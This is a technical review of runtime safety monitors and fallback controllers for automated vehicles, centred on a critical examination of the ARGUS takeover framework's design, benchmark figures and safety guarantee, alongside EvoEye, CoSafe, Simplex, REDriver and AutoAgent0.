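1. For every simulated run so far, the program calculates the monitor's average error, the gap between the predicted risk and the truth (1 if a collision followed within three seconds, 0 if not).
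2. It picks an earlier run at random and looks at others with similar settings. If the errors among them are large or vary a lot, it will probably try another scenario nearby. Otherwise, it is more likely to draw a fresh one from the whole range.
3. It simulates the new scenario and adds the recording to the training data.
4. After every 20 new runs, it retrains the monitor, recalculates all the errors and continues, for another six hours in total.

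Ordinary scenario searches look for crashes, including ones the monitor already predicts. This search also learns from safe runs where the monitor raised a false alarm. The table gives the frame-by-frame results in percent, with thresholds set for a 5% false positive rate.

| Monitor | Highway recall | Highway precision | Junction recall | Junction precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to collision | 0.0 | 0.0 | 35.0 | 51.3 |
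| RSS | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 40.5 |
| Autoencoder on Apollo's messages | 11.1 | 5.7 | 23.4 | 32.6 |
| EvoEye before the search | 48.9 | 21.7 | 64.8 | 71.1 |
| The same, plus six hours of random runs | 42.6 | 23.2 | 69.5 | 69.3 |
| The same, plus six hours of searching for crashes | 39.9 | 22.4 | 65.8 | 70.7 |
| The same, plus six hours of EvoEye's search | 56.4 | 24.8 | 75.0 | 68.5 |

The monitor's design, before any search, produced the largest gain over existing monitors, 37.8 points of recall on the highway. The search added another 7.5 points there and 10.2 at the junction, while extra random runs lowered recall on the highway. Of the dangerous frames that the first monitor missed, the improved one caught 31% on the highway and 48% at the junction, compared with 14% and 39% with random runs instead of the search. The monitor is small enough to run in 2.5 milliseconds on an ordinary processor.

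Before the search, EvoEye raised an alarm in all 25 highway runs that ended in a collision and in 98 of the 99 at the junction, with median warning times of 4.2 and 2.8 seconds. Cheng and colleagues labelled only the last three seconds before a crash as dangerous, so at least half of the first highway warnings came on frames labelled safe. Some may have been good early warnings. But the published precision implies that EvoEye also raised an alarm in 42 of the 50 highway runs without a collision, which makes its perfect detection record on the highway less impressive.

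The same calculation shows how much smoothing and a stricter threshold helped:

| Target false positive rate | Frames in a row | Highway crashes detected (of 25) | Safe highway runs with an alarm (of 50) | Junction crashes detected (of 99) | Safe junction runs with an alarm (of 33) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 25 | 42 | 98 | 26 |
| 5% | 3 | 25 | 39 | 91 | 18 |
| 1% | 1 | 21 | 30 | 64 | 4 |
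| 1% | 3 | 16 | 19 | 55 | 2 |

On the highway, requiring three alarms in a row at the 5% setting removed false alarms from only three runs. The actual false positive rate there was about 7%, because Cheng and colleagues had set the threshold using other runs. Even at 7%, independent errors would have produced three false alarms in a row in only about seven of the 50 runs. This happened in 39, so the monitor's errors persist from frame to frame. The stricter threshold reduced false alarms much more, especially at the junction, but the monitor then missed about a third of the crashes there.

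These results come from one simulator, and the training and test runs used the same two kinds of scenario. EvoEye predicts only collisions, so it would not warn of a car about to pass a school bus or stall on a ramp. Cheng and colleagues also measured the alarms without using them to control the car.

### When the monitor misses the same object

EvoEye depends on Apollo's own perception. If Apollo fails to detect a lorry, the planner treats the road as empty. The lorry is also missing from the messages that EvoEye reads, so EvoEye rates driving on as safe. Time to collision, RSS and projection have the same weakness whenever they take their distances from the driving software.

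In the recorded drives that Xiong and colleagues studied, between 10.6% and 20.7% of collisions involved an object that the driving model had not detected. In one simulated run, UniAD missed a bus in front of the car, RiskMonitor predicted no crash, and the car crashed. The version of RiskMonitor that used only internal summaries still rated most collisions with undetected objects as riskier than normal driving, perhaps because those summaries retain traces of objects missing from the model's detections. But at a 10% false positive rate, it caught fewer of these collisions than of others. It caught few on UniAD, whose later stages receive only the road users it is tracking.

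A car has difficulty noticing that it has missed an object because it has nothing to compare its perception with. Schubert, Loba and colleagues (2026) point out in *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements* that a car cannot directly measure its chance of missing a pedestrian while it drives. They suggest indirect signs, such as the perception model's uncertainty, the weather, the time of day and the car's speed. The car could use these signs to decide to be more careful in heavy rain, but not to detect a person standing in front of it.

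A more direct approach is to give the monitor its own way of detecting obstacles. *Perception Simplex* (2022) describes a safety layer that guards against missed obstacles without relying on machine learning, so that engineers can verify when it will work. Comparing separate sources can also help locate a fault. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (2022) distinguishes detecting a failure from identifying which component failed, because the right response may depend on the component. For example, a car might continue slowly on lidar if its camera fails, but might have to stop if it can no longer determine its position.

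If an independent second detector can stop the car whenever it reports an obstacle, its false alarms will stop the car too. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving A Lightweight Monitoring Approach* (2021) leaves open whether engineers can build a second channel that is both different enough from the first and equally good, and notes that the weakest channel often determines how the whole system behaves.

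## Taking control and handing it back: the Argus framework

When its monitor raises an alarm, ARGUS passes control from the main driving software to a second controller in the same vehicle, without a human taking the wheel. The second controller keeps driving, around the obstacle if it can, and ARGUS returns control to the main software once that software's plans look safe again. The work, by Wang and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai, was on the programme of a software engineering conference in November 2025. ARGUS is a useful case to study closely because it attempts all three parts of resilience (detection, adaptation and recovery) and its published numbers are detailed enough to check.

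Argus has a monitor, a gate and a mitigator, which is the second controller. Every plan from the end-to-end model passes through the gate before it reaches the steering, throttle and brakes. The model stays unchanged, so engineers can attach Argus to different driving systems.

### From a reading to a takeover

The monitor uses an overhead view of the scene that shows the position, heading, speed and size of everything nearby. In the realistic version of ARGUS, a vision model called BEVFormer builds this view from the car's cameras. In an idealised version, the simulator supplies the true positions.

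From this view, the monitor projects every vehicle's motion three seconds ahead. It uses the kinematic bicycle model, which treats a car as if it had one front and one rear wheel. For a vehicle at position (*x*, *y*) with heading *θ*, speed *v*, acceleration *a*, steering angle *δ* and length *L*, the model is

d*x*/d*t* = *v* cos *θ*, d*y*/d*t* = *v* sin *θ*, d*θ*/d*t* = *v* tan *δ* ÷ *L*, d*v*/d*t* = *a*

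The monitor reads the car's own acceleration and steering from the model's plan. It estimates other vehicles' acceleration and steering from the change in their speed and heading between the last two frames. It assumes pedestrians will keep walking at the same speed in the same direction.

Over the three seconds, the monitor enlarges the box around the car to 130% of the car's true dimensions and the boxes around other vehicles to 200% of theirs. Pedestrians' boxes are always 150% of true size. The monitor then runs three tests in each frame.

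The collision test finds the earliest future frame in which the car's box overlaps another. It records a danger only if that frame is no later than the one predicted a frame ago. For example, if two consecutive predictions both put the collision at frame 240, the model is doing nothing to avoid it, and the reading is 1. If the model starts to slow down and the second prediction moves to frame 246, the reading is 0. This rule reduces false alarms, but it can also miss a car that is braking too late, as long as the predicted collision keeps moving slightly later.

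The stop-signal test puts a virtual box on the road, 3 metres square for a stop sign. It records a danger if the car is going to cross the box without slowing to 0.1 metres a second. The stall test records a danger if the car is moving slower than that anywhere outside such a box, so it would probably also flag a car waiting far back in the queue at a red light.

The gate keeps the latest five collision readings and the latest five stop-signal readings, and blocks the model's plan when at least four of the five in either window are 1. Wang and colleagues write that the count must exceed the threshold, but their tests imply that reaching it is enough. They tried a window of one reading with a threshold of one and a window of five with a threshold of five, where no count can exceed the threshold, and ARGUS still caught most violations at both settings. For stalls, every reading in the window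 must be 1, but the paper does not give the window's length.

Returning control takes longer than taking it. After a takeover, the monitor keeps checking the model's new plans, and the gate lets one through only after 20 clear readings in a row. In the simulator, four bad readings take a fifth of a second and 20 clear ones take one second. The difference makes control less likely to switch back and forth while a danger is passing.

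### One blocked lane

In one of the published examples, a parked vehicle partly blocks the lane of a car driven by UniAD, and the only way past is to move into a lane of traffic going the same way. UniAD finds no workable path and stops for good. With ARGUS attached, the car gets through as follows:

1. The monitor records a stall in frame after frame. When the stall window is full, the gate blocks UniAD's plan and the mitigator takes over.
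2. The mitigator draws a smooth curve from the car to the next navigation point and places waypoints along it. Some of them may fall on the parked vehicle.
3. It lays a grid of squares, about a metre wide, over the area around the car. It widens every obstacle and road edge by half the car's length and closes the squares they cover.
4. Where the waypoints run through closed squares, it looks for a way around with A*, a standard shortest-path search. Extra costs discourage sharp turns and straying from the original curve. It then smooths the result.
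5. It sets a speed along the new path that allows for the traffic in the next lane, and the car pulls out.
6. Once the car is past and UniAD has produced 20 clear readings, the gate lets UniAD's next plan through and the trip continues.

The safety margin in step 3 could leave the car stuck on a narrower street. Suppose a van takes up 2 metres of a road 7 metres wide, leaving 5 metres for a car 4.6 metres long and 1.9 metres wide. Margins of 2.3 metres each beside the van and along the far kerb would leave only 0.4 metres for the centre of the car, which is less than one square of the grid.

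### The speed formula

The mitigator chooses its speed with the intelligent driver model (IDM), a formula for how drivers follow the vehicle in front. Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing (2008), in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, a paper that first appeared in 2000, used it to reproduce traffic jams on German motorways. In the version that ARGUS uses,

acceleration = *a* × [1 − (*v* ÷ *v*₀)⁴ − (*g* ÷ *s*)²]

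*g* = *s*₀ + *vT* + *v*Δ*v* ÷ (2√(*ab*))

Here *v* is the car's speed, *v*₀ its desired speed, *s* the gap to the vehicle in front and Δ*v* the speed at which that gap is closing. On an empty road, the last term in the brackets vanishes and the car accelerates until it reaches *v*₀. As *s* shrinks towards the desired gap *g*, the last term grows and the car brakes. The desired gap consists of a fixed distance *s*₀, a distance that grows with speed, and an extra allowance when the car is closing in. The remaining settings are the time gap *T*, the maximum acceleration *a* and the comfortable braking rate *b*.

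The original formula considers one vehicle ahead in one lane. ARGUS applies it separately to several "leading actors": the nearest vehicle on the new path, static obstacles on the path, stop signals, and any actor the monitor expects the car to hit within three seconds. It then uses the lowest resulting speed. When the lane is blocked, a car approaching in the next lane can therefore limit the mitigator's speed even though that car isn't in front.

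Wang and colleagues chose settings that are far from conservative, although they call this a conservative driving strategy. The table compares their settings with those of Treiber and colleagues and those of PDM-Lite, a rule-based driver for the CARLA simulator, described in *DriveLM* (2023).

| Setting | Treiber and colleagues | PDM-Lite | ARGUS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time gap *T* (s) | 1.6 | 0.25 behind vehicles, 0.1 otherwise | 0.25 |
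| Maximum acceleration *a* (m/s²) | 0.73 | 24 | 11 |
| Braking *b* (m/s²) | 1.67 | 8.7 at low speed, 3.72 above 6 m/s | 20 |

Ordinary tyres on dry asphalt can slow a car at roughly 8 to 10 m/s², so a comfortable braking rate of 20 m/s² is beyond any normal car. The value affects when the car starts to brake. Suppose the speed limit is 50 kilometres an hour. ARGUS aims for 72% of the limit, or 10 metres a second, and keeps a fixed distance of 4 metres. If a van is standing 25 metres ahead, the desired gap is 4 + 2.5 + 3.4 = 9.9 metres, and the formula gives

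11 × [1 − 1 − (9.9 ÷ 25)²] ≈ −1.7 m/s²

With the time gap, acceleration and braking rate from Treiber and colleagues, the car would already be braking at 5 m/s². Stopping within 25 metres takes at least 2 m/s², so ARGUS brakes too gently at first and has to brake harder later. A step-by-step calculation with the formula shows that braking stays below 2 m/s² until the van is less than 11 metres away, then rises above 8 m/s². The car still stops about 3 metres short of the van. It would also avoid the van on a wet road, because avoiding it never takes more than 4 m/s² in this example, but the ride would be unpleasant for the passengers.

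### What the tests measured

Wang and colleagues attached ARGUS to three end-to-end models, TCP, UniAD and VAD, and to Apollo 7.0, a modular system. Each drove 240 routes in CARLA. Of these, 220 were Bench2Drive routes, which are about 150 metres long with one critical scenario each. The other 20 came from the CARLA leaderboard's validation set and are about 12 kilometres long, with around 90 critical scenarios each, according to the project page. Wang and colleagues repeated every experiment five times and averaged the results. The table shows each system alone and then with the camera-based version of ARGUS.

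| System | Success rate, short routes (%) | Driving score, short routes | Route completion, long routes (%) | Driving score, long routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 14.55 → 32.73 | 39.28 → 60.18 | 2.21 → 4.78 | 0.84 → 1.56 |
| UniAD | 14.09 → 39.55 | 44.62 → 68.61 | 2.05 → 9.38 | 0.50 → 2.11 |
| VAD | 17.27 → 39.09 | 43.31 → 66.98 | 0.93 → 6.15 | 0.37 → 1.60 |
| Apollo | 12.73 → 36.81 | 37.16 → 60.56 | 2.12 → 4.52 | 0.74 → 1.96 |

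On the short routes, ARGUS more than doubled the success rate of each of the four systems and raised each driving score by more than 20 points. On Apollo, it also beat REDriver, a method that adjusts Apollo's planned paths to obey traffic rules. REDriver raised Apollo's driving score to 52.44.

The abstract instead reports an average improvement of 150.30% in driving score for the three end-to-end models. That figure is the mean of 53.88% on the short routes and 246.72% on the long ones. The long-route figure is so high because the starting scores were close to zero. VAD's score, for example, rose from 0.37 to 1.60 out of 100, which counts as an improvement of 332%. On average, VAD covered about 110 metres of each 12-kilometre route by itself and about 740 metres with ARGUS. No system completed a long route without a violation, with or without ARGUS. The short-route figure of 53.88% is therefore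 the more informative one.

The 64.38% reduction in violations claimed for ARGUS is also an average, taken over the reductions in collisions, ignored stop signals and stalls on each of the two sets of routes. The project page gives both headline figures as "up to" amounts. One of the six reductions looks slightly too high. The paper reports 51.44% for ignored stop signals on the short routes, but the rates in its table give about 47%. This hardly affects the average. Adding up all violations per kilometre across the three models, instead of averaging percentages, gives a reduction of 58% on the short routes and 77% on the long ones, so the headline figure is a fair summary.

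This table gives the number of violations per kilometre on the short routes for each model alone, with ARGUS using cameras, and with ARGUS using true positions from the simulator.

| Model | Collisions | Ignored stop signals | Stalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 8.23 → 4.31 → 4.19 | 0.21 → 0.17 → 0.00 | 3.51 → 0.64 → 0.55 |
| UniAD | 10.66 → 4.90 → 3.90 | 1.51 → 0.20 → 0.00 | 2.30 → 0.61 → 0.48 |
| VAD | 10.67 → 5.16 → 4.14 | 0.41 → 0.26 → 0.00 | 3.11 → 0.92 → 0.44 |

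ARGUS prevented about three quarters of the stalls but only half of the collisions. When given true positions, it eliminated ignored stop signals, but about four collisions per kilometre remained. Better cameras would therefore solve only part of the problem, though these rates are for deliberately difficult routes, not ordinary streets.

The results by type of scenario follow the same pattern. Bench2Drive sorts its routes into five driving skills. With ARGUS, UniAD's success rate rose from 20% to 65% in emergency braking and from 13% to 51% in obeying traffic signs. In overtaking, TCP and VAD stayed at 20% and UniAD rose from 13% to 22%. With true positions, the overtaking rates rose to between 33% and 51%. Overtaking routes require the kind of manoeuvre that got UniAD past the parked vehicle, so that example shows what ARGUS can do, but not what it typically did with cameras. A likely explanation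 is that ARGUS often got a stalled car moving again, but the car then collided with something or ran out of time.

### Which takeovers were necessary

Wang and colleagues call a takeover necessary if it came in the three seconds before a violation. Over the three models, precision averaged 0.639 and recall, here the share of violations that a takeover preceded, averaged 0.942. The F3 score, which combines the two but gives recall much more weight, was 0.899. With true positions, precision rose to 0.691 and recall to 0.970.

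False alarms matter less for ARGUS than for a system that brakes at every alarm, because during an unnecessary takeover the mitigator drives the car for a second or more. But its precision, like any monitor's, would be lower on ordinary roads, and each false alarm would put the car under a controller that follows other vehicles very closely.

A recall of 94% is hard to reconcile with the remaining collisions unless many takeovers came too late or the mitigator responded badly. The definition allows for both, since a takeover a tenth of a second before impact counts as much as one three seconds before. It is also unclear how the researchers identified violations, because a successful takeover prevents the violation that would have proved it necessary. The test makes sense only with records of what the car would have done without help, and the paper does not say whether it used such records.

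### Taking the parts away

For the remaining experiments, Wang and colleagues used only ten short routes, because testing one system on all 240 takes at least five days. In one experiment, they removed parts of the mitigator. The table shows the driving scores.

| Mitigator | TCP | UniAD | VAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDM alone | 55.38 | 52.86 | 50.99 |
| With rerouting | 57.14 | 59.33 | 53.43 |
| With extra leading actors | 64.61 | 77.42 | 69.64 |
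| With both | 74.87 | 83.61 | 83.91 |

Each part deals with a different violation. Rerouting eliminated stalls but left UniAD with nearly nine collisions per kilometre. The extra leading actors eliminated collisions for UniAD and VAD, but without rerouting, both completed slightly less of their routes than with plain IDM, because a car that brakes for an obstacle and can't steer around it waits behind it. With both parts on, all three systems had no stalls, and only TCP still had collisions, at one per kilometre. (The paper's text swaps these results, reporting that collisions fell by 100% and stalls by 94%.) A controller that can steer around obstacles as well as brake for them can therefore reduce both collisions and stalls, rather than trading one for the other.

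Another experiment varied the gate's settings, using UniAD. Precision, recall and success rate are in percent.

| Window | Readings needed | Clear readings for return | Precision | Recall | Success rate | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 20 | 30.0 | 100.0 | 30 | 78.49 |
| 3 | 2 | 20 | 40.0 | 100.0 | 40 | 72.37 |
| 5 | 3 | 20 | 50.0 | 100.0 | 40 | 80.63 |
| 5 | 4 | 20 | 66.7 | 100.0 | 60 | 83.61 |
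| 5 | 5 | 20 | 57.1 | 66.7 | 20 | 68.72 |
| 10 | 8 | 20 | 60.0 | 50.0 | 20 | 64.55 |
| 5 | 4 | 10 | 50.0 | 100.0 | 40 | 75.15 |
| 5 | 4 | 40 | 66.7 | 100.0 | 50 | 79.73 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that ARGUS keeps its benefits across different settings, apart from extreme ones, but the results in the table are less reassuring. Requiring all five of five readings instead of four cut the success rate from 60% to 20%. The sample is also tiny. Each route accounts for 10 points of the success rate, and all the precision and recall figures in the table are consistent with a total of six violations. If there were six, requiring four of five readings caught all of them with nine takeovers, while requiring all five caught four with seven. The researchers had also chosen the settings using a small set of Bench2Drive data, so it is unsurprising that those settings did best on Bench2Drive routes.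 It is unknown whether they suit other roads.

The size of the boxes also mattered. Without enlargement, recall fell to 66.7%. When the car's own box grew to 160% and other vehicles' boxes to 300% (with pedestrians' boxes at 200%), recall was perfect but precision fell to 42.9%. Geometry explains much of the fall in precision. Two cars 1.9 metres wide, centred in adjacent 3.5-metre lanes, have their centres 3.5 metres apart. At the standard settings, the half-widths of their fully enlarged boxes add up to 3.1 metres, so the boxes don't overlap. At the largest settings, they add up to 4.4 metres, and the monitor would predict a collision with almost every car driving alongside.

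### Who is driving?

Wang and colleagues do not report how much of the time the mitigator was in control, and they did not test it driving the whole route alone. It is therefore hard to tell whether ARGUS takes over when a competent driving system occasionally runs into trouble or mostly replaces a poor system with a better one.

PDM-Lite, the rule-based driver in *DriveLM*, gives some support to the second possibility. It has much the same parts as the mitigator: an A* search, the bicycle model and the IDM applied to several leading actors. With true information from the simulator, it completed 91.3% of the 20 long validation routes on average, with a driving score of 36.3. The three models with the idealised version of ARGUS also had true positions, but completed only 5% to 12% of the long routes, with driving scores just over 2. The comparison is loose because PDM-Lite had advantages that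 ARGUS lacks, including a detailed map and prepared detours for particular CARLA scenarios. Still, it suggests that handing control back to a weak driving model may be a large part of why the cars completed so little of the routes.

The evidence on recovery is also limited. Wang and colleagues measure recovery by how quickly the system switches controllers, and the gate needs only 0.003 milliseconds to check its windows. Switching speed does not show how long a car took to return to normal driving, how often the gate handed control back, or how often it had to take control again soon afterwards. Those measurements would be needed to distinguish resilience from a higher average score.

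### Testing the guarantee

Guan and colleagues observe that most papers on end-to-end driving offer better benchmark results rather than formal guarantees. Wang and colleagues do guarantee that one of three things is true in every frame: the mitigator is in control and the car is safe, the model is in control and the car is safe without a takeover, or a takeover is necessary and the car will be safe in the next frame.

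The argument has four steps. First, the car starts in a safe state. Second, given accurate perception and dynamics, the monitor detects every hazard of the three kinds it covers. Third, once in control, the mitigator never runs into a leading actor or stalls. Fourth, the gate switches control in far less than one frame.

The condition in the second step fails in practice. On a standard detection measure where perfect perception scores 1, BEVFormer scored 0.62, and its speed estimates were off by about 0.8 metres a second on average. Giving the monitor true positions does not fully meet the condition either, because it also has to predict what other road users will do. It assumes that a walking pedestrian will keep walking and that a driver will hold the same steering angle for three seconds. Even with true positions, it missed 3% of violations.

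The third step relies on the IDM, which is collision-free in theory because the simulated car always brakes as hard as the formula requires. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 6 metres in front of a car travelling at 10 metres a second. With the settings in ARGUS, the required braking is almost 30 m/s², three times the acceleration of gravity. A real car braking at 7 m/s², as in the earlier pedestrian example, could not stop in that distance. The IDM also addresses only collisions with something ahead, so another vehicle could still hit the car from the side. The car can also stall, because under the formula it will wait indefinitely behind an obstacle if the rerouting finds no way around.

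The fourth step includes only the time the gate takes to switch, not the time it first spends waiting for four bad readings. With the cameras, each reading took about 365 milliseconds to compute on the researchers' hardware. A frame of simulated time lasts 50 milliseconds, so the simulation must have run slower than real time. In a real car with the same computer, four readings would take about 1.5 seconds instead of 0.2. They would take more than two seconds if each also had to wait for a new plan from UniAD, which took 535 milliseconds per frame.

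That delay could determine whether the car stops in time. At 50 kilometres an hour, an obstacle that appears 1.5 seconds ahead is 21 metres away. After a delay of 0.2 seconds, the car has 18 metres left and needs 14 to stop if it brakes at 7 m/s². After four readings at 365 milliseconds each, it has about half a metre left. Nearly all of the computing time goes into building the view from above. When the simulator supplied the true positions, a reading took only 4 milliseconds, so faster perception could remove most of the delay. Until someone demonstrates this on a car's own computers, the results apply only to a simulation that pauses while the software computes.

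Because of these gaps, the guarantee applies only to an ideal car. The rate of roughly four collisions per kilometre with true positions is better evidence of how ARGUS performs, although in some of those collisions another vehicle may have run into the car.

### Hazards outside the design

Wang and colleagues say that sensor faults and control delays are outside the scope of ARGUS and would need separate methods. This is a serious limit for a layer meant to provide resilience. In the camera-based version, both the monitor and the mitigator depend on the view that BEVFormer builds, so mud on the lenses could mislead the controller that is meant to keep the car safe. ARGUS also lacks traffic rules that depend on time or place, such as school-zone restrictions, though Wang and colleagues say that engineers could add them. The stop signals they describe are stop signs and red lights, so ARGUS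 as tested would probably not have recognised the extended stop arm of a school bus.

ARGUS also deals with one car at a time, which can create a new problem when several cars use it. *CoSafe* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by much the same group, describes two driverless cars that meet at a junction without signals. A separate takeover in each car can prevent the crash, but then each waits for the other, and neither has the overview needed to decide which goes first.

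CoSafe moves the monitoring to a roadside unit, a fixed installation that exchanges data with the cars by radio. The unit identifies which stationary road users are blocking one another. When it finds a deadlock, it gives priority to the car whose path enters the shared space first, and it stores the decision so that priority does not keep switching between the cars. The same method corrects the flaw in the old stall test, because a stationary car now counts as stalled only if it is not waiting for another road user. In CARLA, on 46 routes with two to eight automated cars each, CoSafe reduced safety violations by an average of 87.8% across seven driving systems. But it needs a roadside unit at the location, and it can help only cars that send the unit their plans and follow the paths it sends back.

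## Other ways to respond while driving

ARGUS responds to an alarm by handing the car to a second controller. Other designs only brake, edit the planned path, or replace an instruction before the car acts on it. These designs can be compared by what triggers the response, what it changes, who or what controls the car in the meantime, and how normal driving resumes.

### A simple controller behind a capable one

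Many of these designs build on the Simplex architecture, which pairs a capable controller that nobody can fully verify with a simple one that engineers trust. A decision module chooses between them. According to Crenshaw (2008), the combined system keeps the safety of the simple controller while gaining the features of the capable one. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares it to a driving instructor's car, with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes. Engineers first proposed Simplex for testing new controllers on safety-critical systems and updating them while they ran, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025).

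The module has to switch while the simple controller can still keep the car safe. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019) calls the states in which this is possible the "recoverable region". If the simple controller only brakes, this region contains every state in which the braking distance is shorter than the distance to the nearest obstacle. A car travelling at 10 metres a second and braking at 7 m/s² needs 7.1 metres to stop. With 20 decisions a second, it covers half a metre between decisions, so the module must switch before the gap falls below about 7.6 metres for the car to stop in time.

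Moving traffic makes the region harder to calculate. The design in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* estimates everywhere the car and other vehicles could be in the near future, and switches controllers if those areas overlap. Control returns to the capable controller once the car is "safe and stable", in the words of *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025).

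This design lets engineers leave the neural network unverified and concentrate on verifying the simple controller and the switch. But the guarantee covers only what the simple controller can do, which is often just braking.

### When braking is the wrong response

Emergency braking is quick and easy to analyse, but it can cause a rear-end collision. Suppose a car travelling at 14 m/s (50 km/h) brakes at 7 m/s² and stops within 14 metres. A human driver following 15 metres behind at the same speed takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes just as hard. That driver covers 21 metres before braking and hits the stopped car at about 9 m/s (33 km/h). If the first car had braked at 3 m/s², the driver behind would have had time to stop, but the first car would have needed 33 metres. Gentle braking therefore helps only when the car detects the danger early.

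Braking can also leave the car stuck. *AutoAgent0* (2026) tested several responses with SparseDriveV2, an end-to-end model, on Fail2Drive, the simulated benchmark that pairs standard routes with unfamiliar versions of them. The model alone succeeded on 63.8% of 160 routes. The success rate was 55.6% when unsafe distances under the RSS rules triggered braking, 48.8% when an optimizer adjusted the speed along the planned path, and 46.3% when the model's uncertainty triggered slowing. In one example, the optimizer braked for an obstacle, and the car then stalled until time ran out.

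These results probably understate what braking can do, because each response could replace the model's plan only if it scored higher on a measure that also rewards progress. In one run with animals crossing the road, the RSS response was to brake, but the original plan scored higher and the car later collided. The drop in success is still plausible, since a car that can only slow down cannot get past a permanent obstacle.

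### Repairing the plan

A milder response leaves the original driving system in charge and corrects its plan. *REDriver* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2024) does this for Apollo, using Chinese traffic law as the standard. It expresses the laws in signal temporal logic, a language for rules about how measured quantities change over time. A simple rule is "always, speed < 90". For a car going straight on, the red-light rule is roughly "always, if the light is red and the car is within 2 metres of the stop line or the junction, its speed must soon fall below 0.5 metres a second".

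REDriver calculates a margin of compliance for each plan. If the limit is 90 kilometres an hour and the planned top speed is 85, the margin is 5. A margin of zero or less means the plan breaks the rule. If a rule requires several conditions at once, REDriver uses the smallest of their margins, and if it allows alternatives, REDriver uses the largest. If a condition must always hold, REDriver uses its smallest margin over the whole plan.

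Researchers also call this margin "robustness", which is a third sense of the word. Unlike the earlier two, it describes one plan under one rule, so a car can have a large margin at a red light and still drive badly in fog.

In an example from Sun and colleagues, a car is 44 metres from the stop line at a junction, and Apollo predicts that the light will turn red within eight seconds.

| Time (s) | Planned distance to line (m) | Expected light | Margin up to this time |
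|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44.00 | Green | 42.00 |
| 2 | 30.66 | Yellow | 28.66 |
| 4 | 19.17 | Yellow | 17.17 |
| 6 | 8.15 | Yellow | 6.15 |
| 8 | −0.75 | Red | 0 (violation) |

In the first four rows, the margin is the distance minus 2 metres, because the rule doesn't apply to a car farther from the line than that. Suppose REDriver must act when the margin falls below 10, which first happens at six seconds. It then works out how strongly the margin depends on each quantity in the plan that it can change. The distances to the stop line and to the junction matter most, with a gradient of 0.5 each, so the correction is

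(10 − 6.15) ÷ 0.5 = 7.7 metres

REDriver moves the position planned for the six-second mark 7.7 metres back. This raises the margin there to 13.85, which is more than the target because the move increases both distances.

The repair leaves the rest of the plan unchanged, including the last position, 0.75 metres past the line. If the car followed the whole repaired plan, it would still run the red light. The method therefore depends on Apollo, which replans continually, making a new plan before then, and on REDriver checking that plan too. Control never passes to another controller, so it never has to be handed back.

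Sun and colleagues tested REDriver in simulation at three junctions where Apollo was known to break the traffic-light law, with 100 runs for each setting. With the threshold that turned out best for each junction, the share of runs that obeyed the law rose from 40% to 99%, from 18% to 96%, and from 45% to 55%. At the first two junctions, Apollo had been hesitating at green lights, and the repairs got it moving. At the third, in heavy traffic, Apollo sometimes issued a stop command that overrode any plan, including a repaired one.

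The threshold needs careful tuning. At the second junction, raising it from 0.9 to 1.0 increased the share of plans that REDriver altered from 4% to 43%, and compliance fell from 96% to 35%. Each check took less than 12 milliseconds. REDriver got Apollo to obey seven of the 14 traffic rules tested in most runs. Sun and colleagues attribute the failures on the other seven to missing simulator features, such as fog lights.

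They also assume accurate sensor data. An engineer could easily write a rule in this language about stopping for school buses, but it would not help a car that failed to recognise the bus's stop arm.

### Choosing a recovery manoeuvre

*AutoAgent0* adds a checking and recovery layer to an existing driving model. Fixed rules test each plan for faults such as collisions, leaving the road and lack of progress. The rules use scene information from a separate detector, so the layer can catch some objects that the driving model missed. If camera and lidar data conflict about an object, the layer can query a vision-language model, a general AI model that interprets images and text, to check whether the object is real.

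The layer takes over when every plan from the driving model fails the test:

1. The vision-language model receives front-camera images and the reasons for the rejections. It picks one of up to 15 manoeuvres, which include waiting, creeping forward, reversing, and borrowing the next lane to pass an obstacle.
2. Conventional software generates versions of that manoeuvre with different speeds and sideways distances, and tests each of them.
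3. If they all fail, the vision-language model gets the reasons and picks again. After three unsuccessful attempts, the car brakes.
4. When a manoeuvre ends, the layer tests new plans from the driving model, which resumes control if one passes.

Feedback from a failed attempt can help a driving system choose its next maneuver. In one run with a vehicle blocking the way, Anthropic's Opus 5 tried to pass on the right and failed. It then reversed to make room, tried the right again and got through. Qwen3.5-9B, a smaller model, crept, swerved and crept again while misreading which way the other vehicle was moving. That run ended in a collision and a timeout.

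The table shows what each part of the layer added to SparseDriveV2 on Fail2Drive, with Opus 5 choosing the manoeuvres. Without recovery planning, the car braked when no plan passed.

| Set-up | Success rate (%) | Driving score | Collisions per route |
|---|---|---|---|
| SparseDriveV2 alone | 63.4 | 66.5 | 0.445 |
| With plan checking | 60.0 | 69.1 | 0.095 |
| With checking and the improved scene | 74.0 | 76.0 | 0.050 |
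| With checking, the improved scene and recovery | 83.4 | 80.0 | 0.145 |
| The same, with true positions from the simulator | 90.3 | 81.4 | 0.110 |

Checking and braking prevented most collisions but slightly reduced the success rate. Recovery manoeuvres completed many more routes but had nearly three times as many collisions as braking with the same improved scene. Choosing between them means weighing safety against usefulness, and a higher driving score isn't enough to decide that.

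A longer list of manoeuvres did not by itself improve success. When the layer picked them at random, success was 73.0%, slightly below braking, with 0.210 collisions per route. Giving the vision-language model the reasons for each rejection raised success from 77.3% to 83.4% with the same number of attempts.

Other driving models improved too. UniAD's success rate rose from 32.0% to 69.0%, although part of that gain may reflect better perception, since UniAD uses only cameras and the added detector also used lidar. BridgeDrive, which supplied the detector, improved from 85.0% to 90.3%.

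*AutoAgent0* also measures recovery directly, as the share of recovery attempts that led to a sustained return to normal driving. The share was 67.4% with Opus 5 and 71.0% with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Yet the system completed 83.4% of routes with either model, because a car that recovers from one blockage can still fail at the next.

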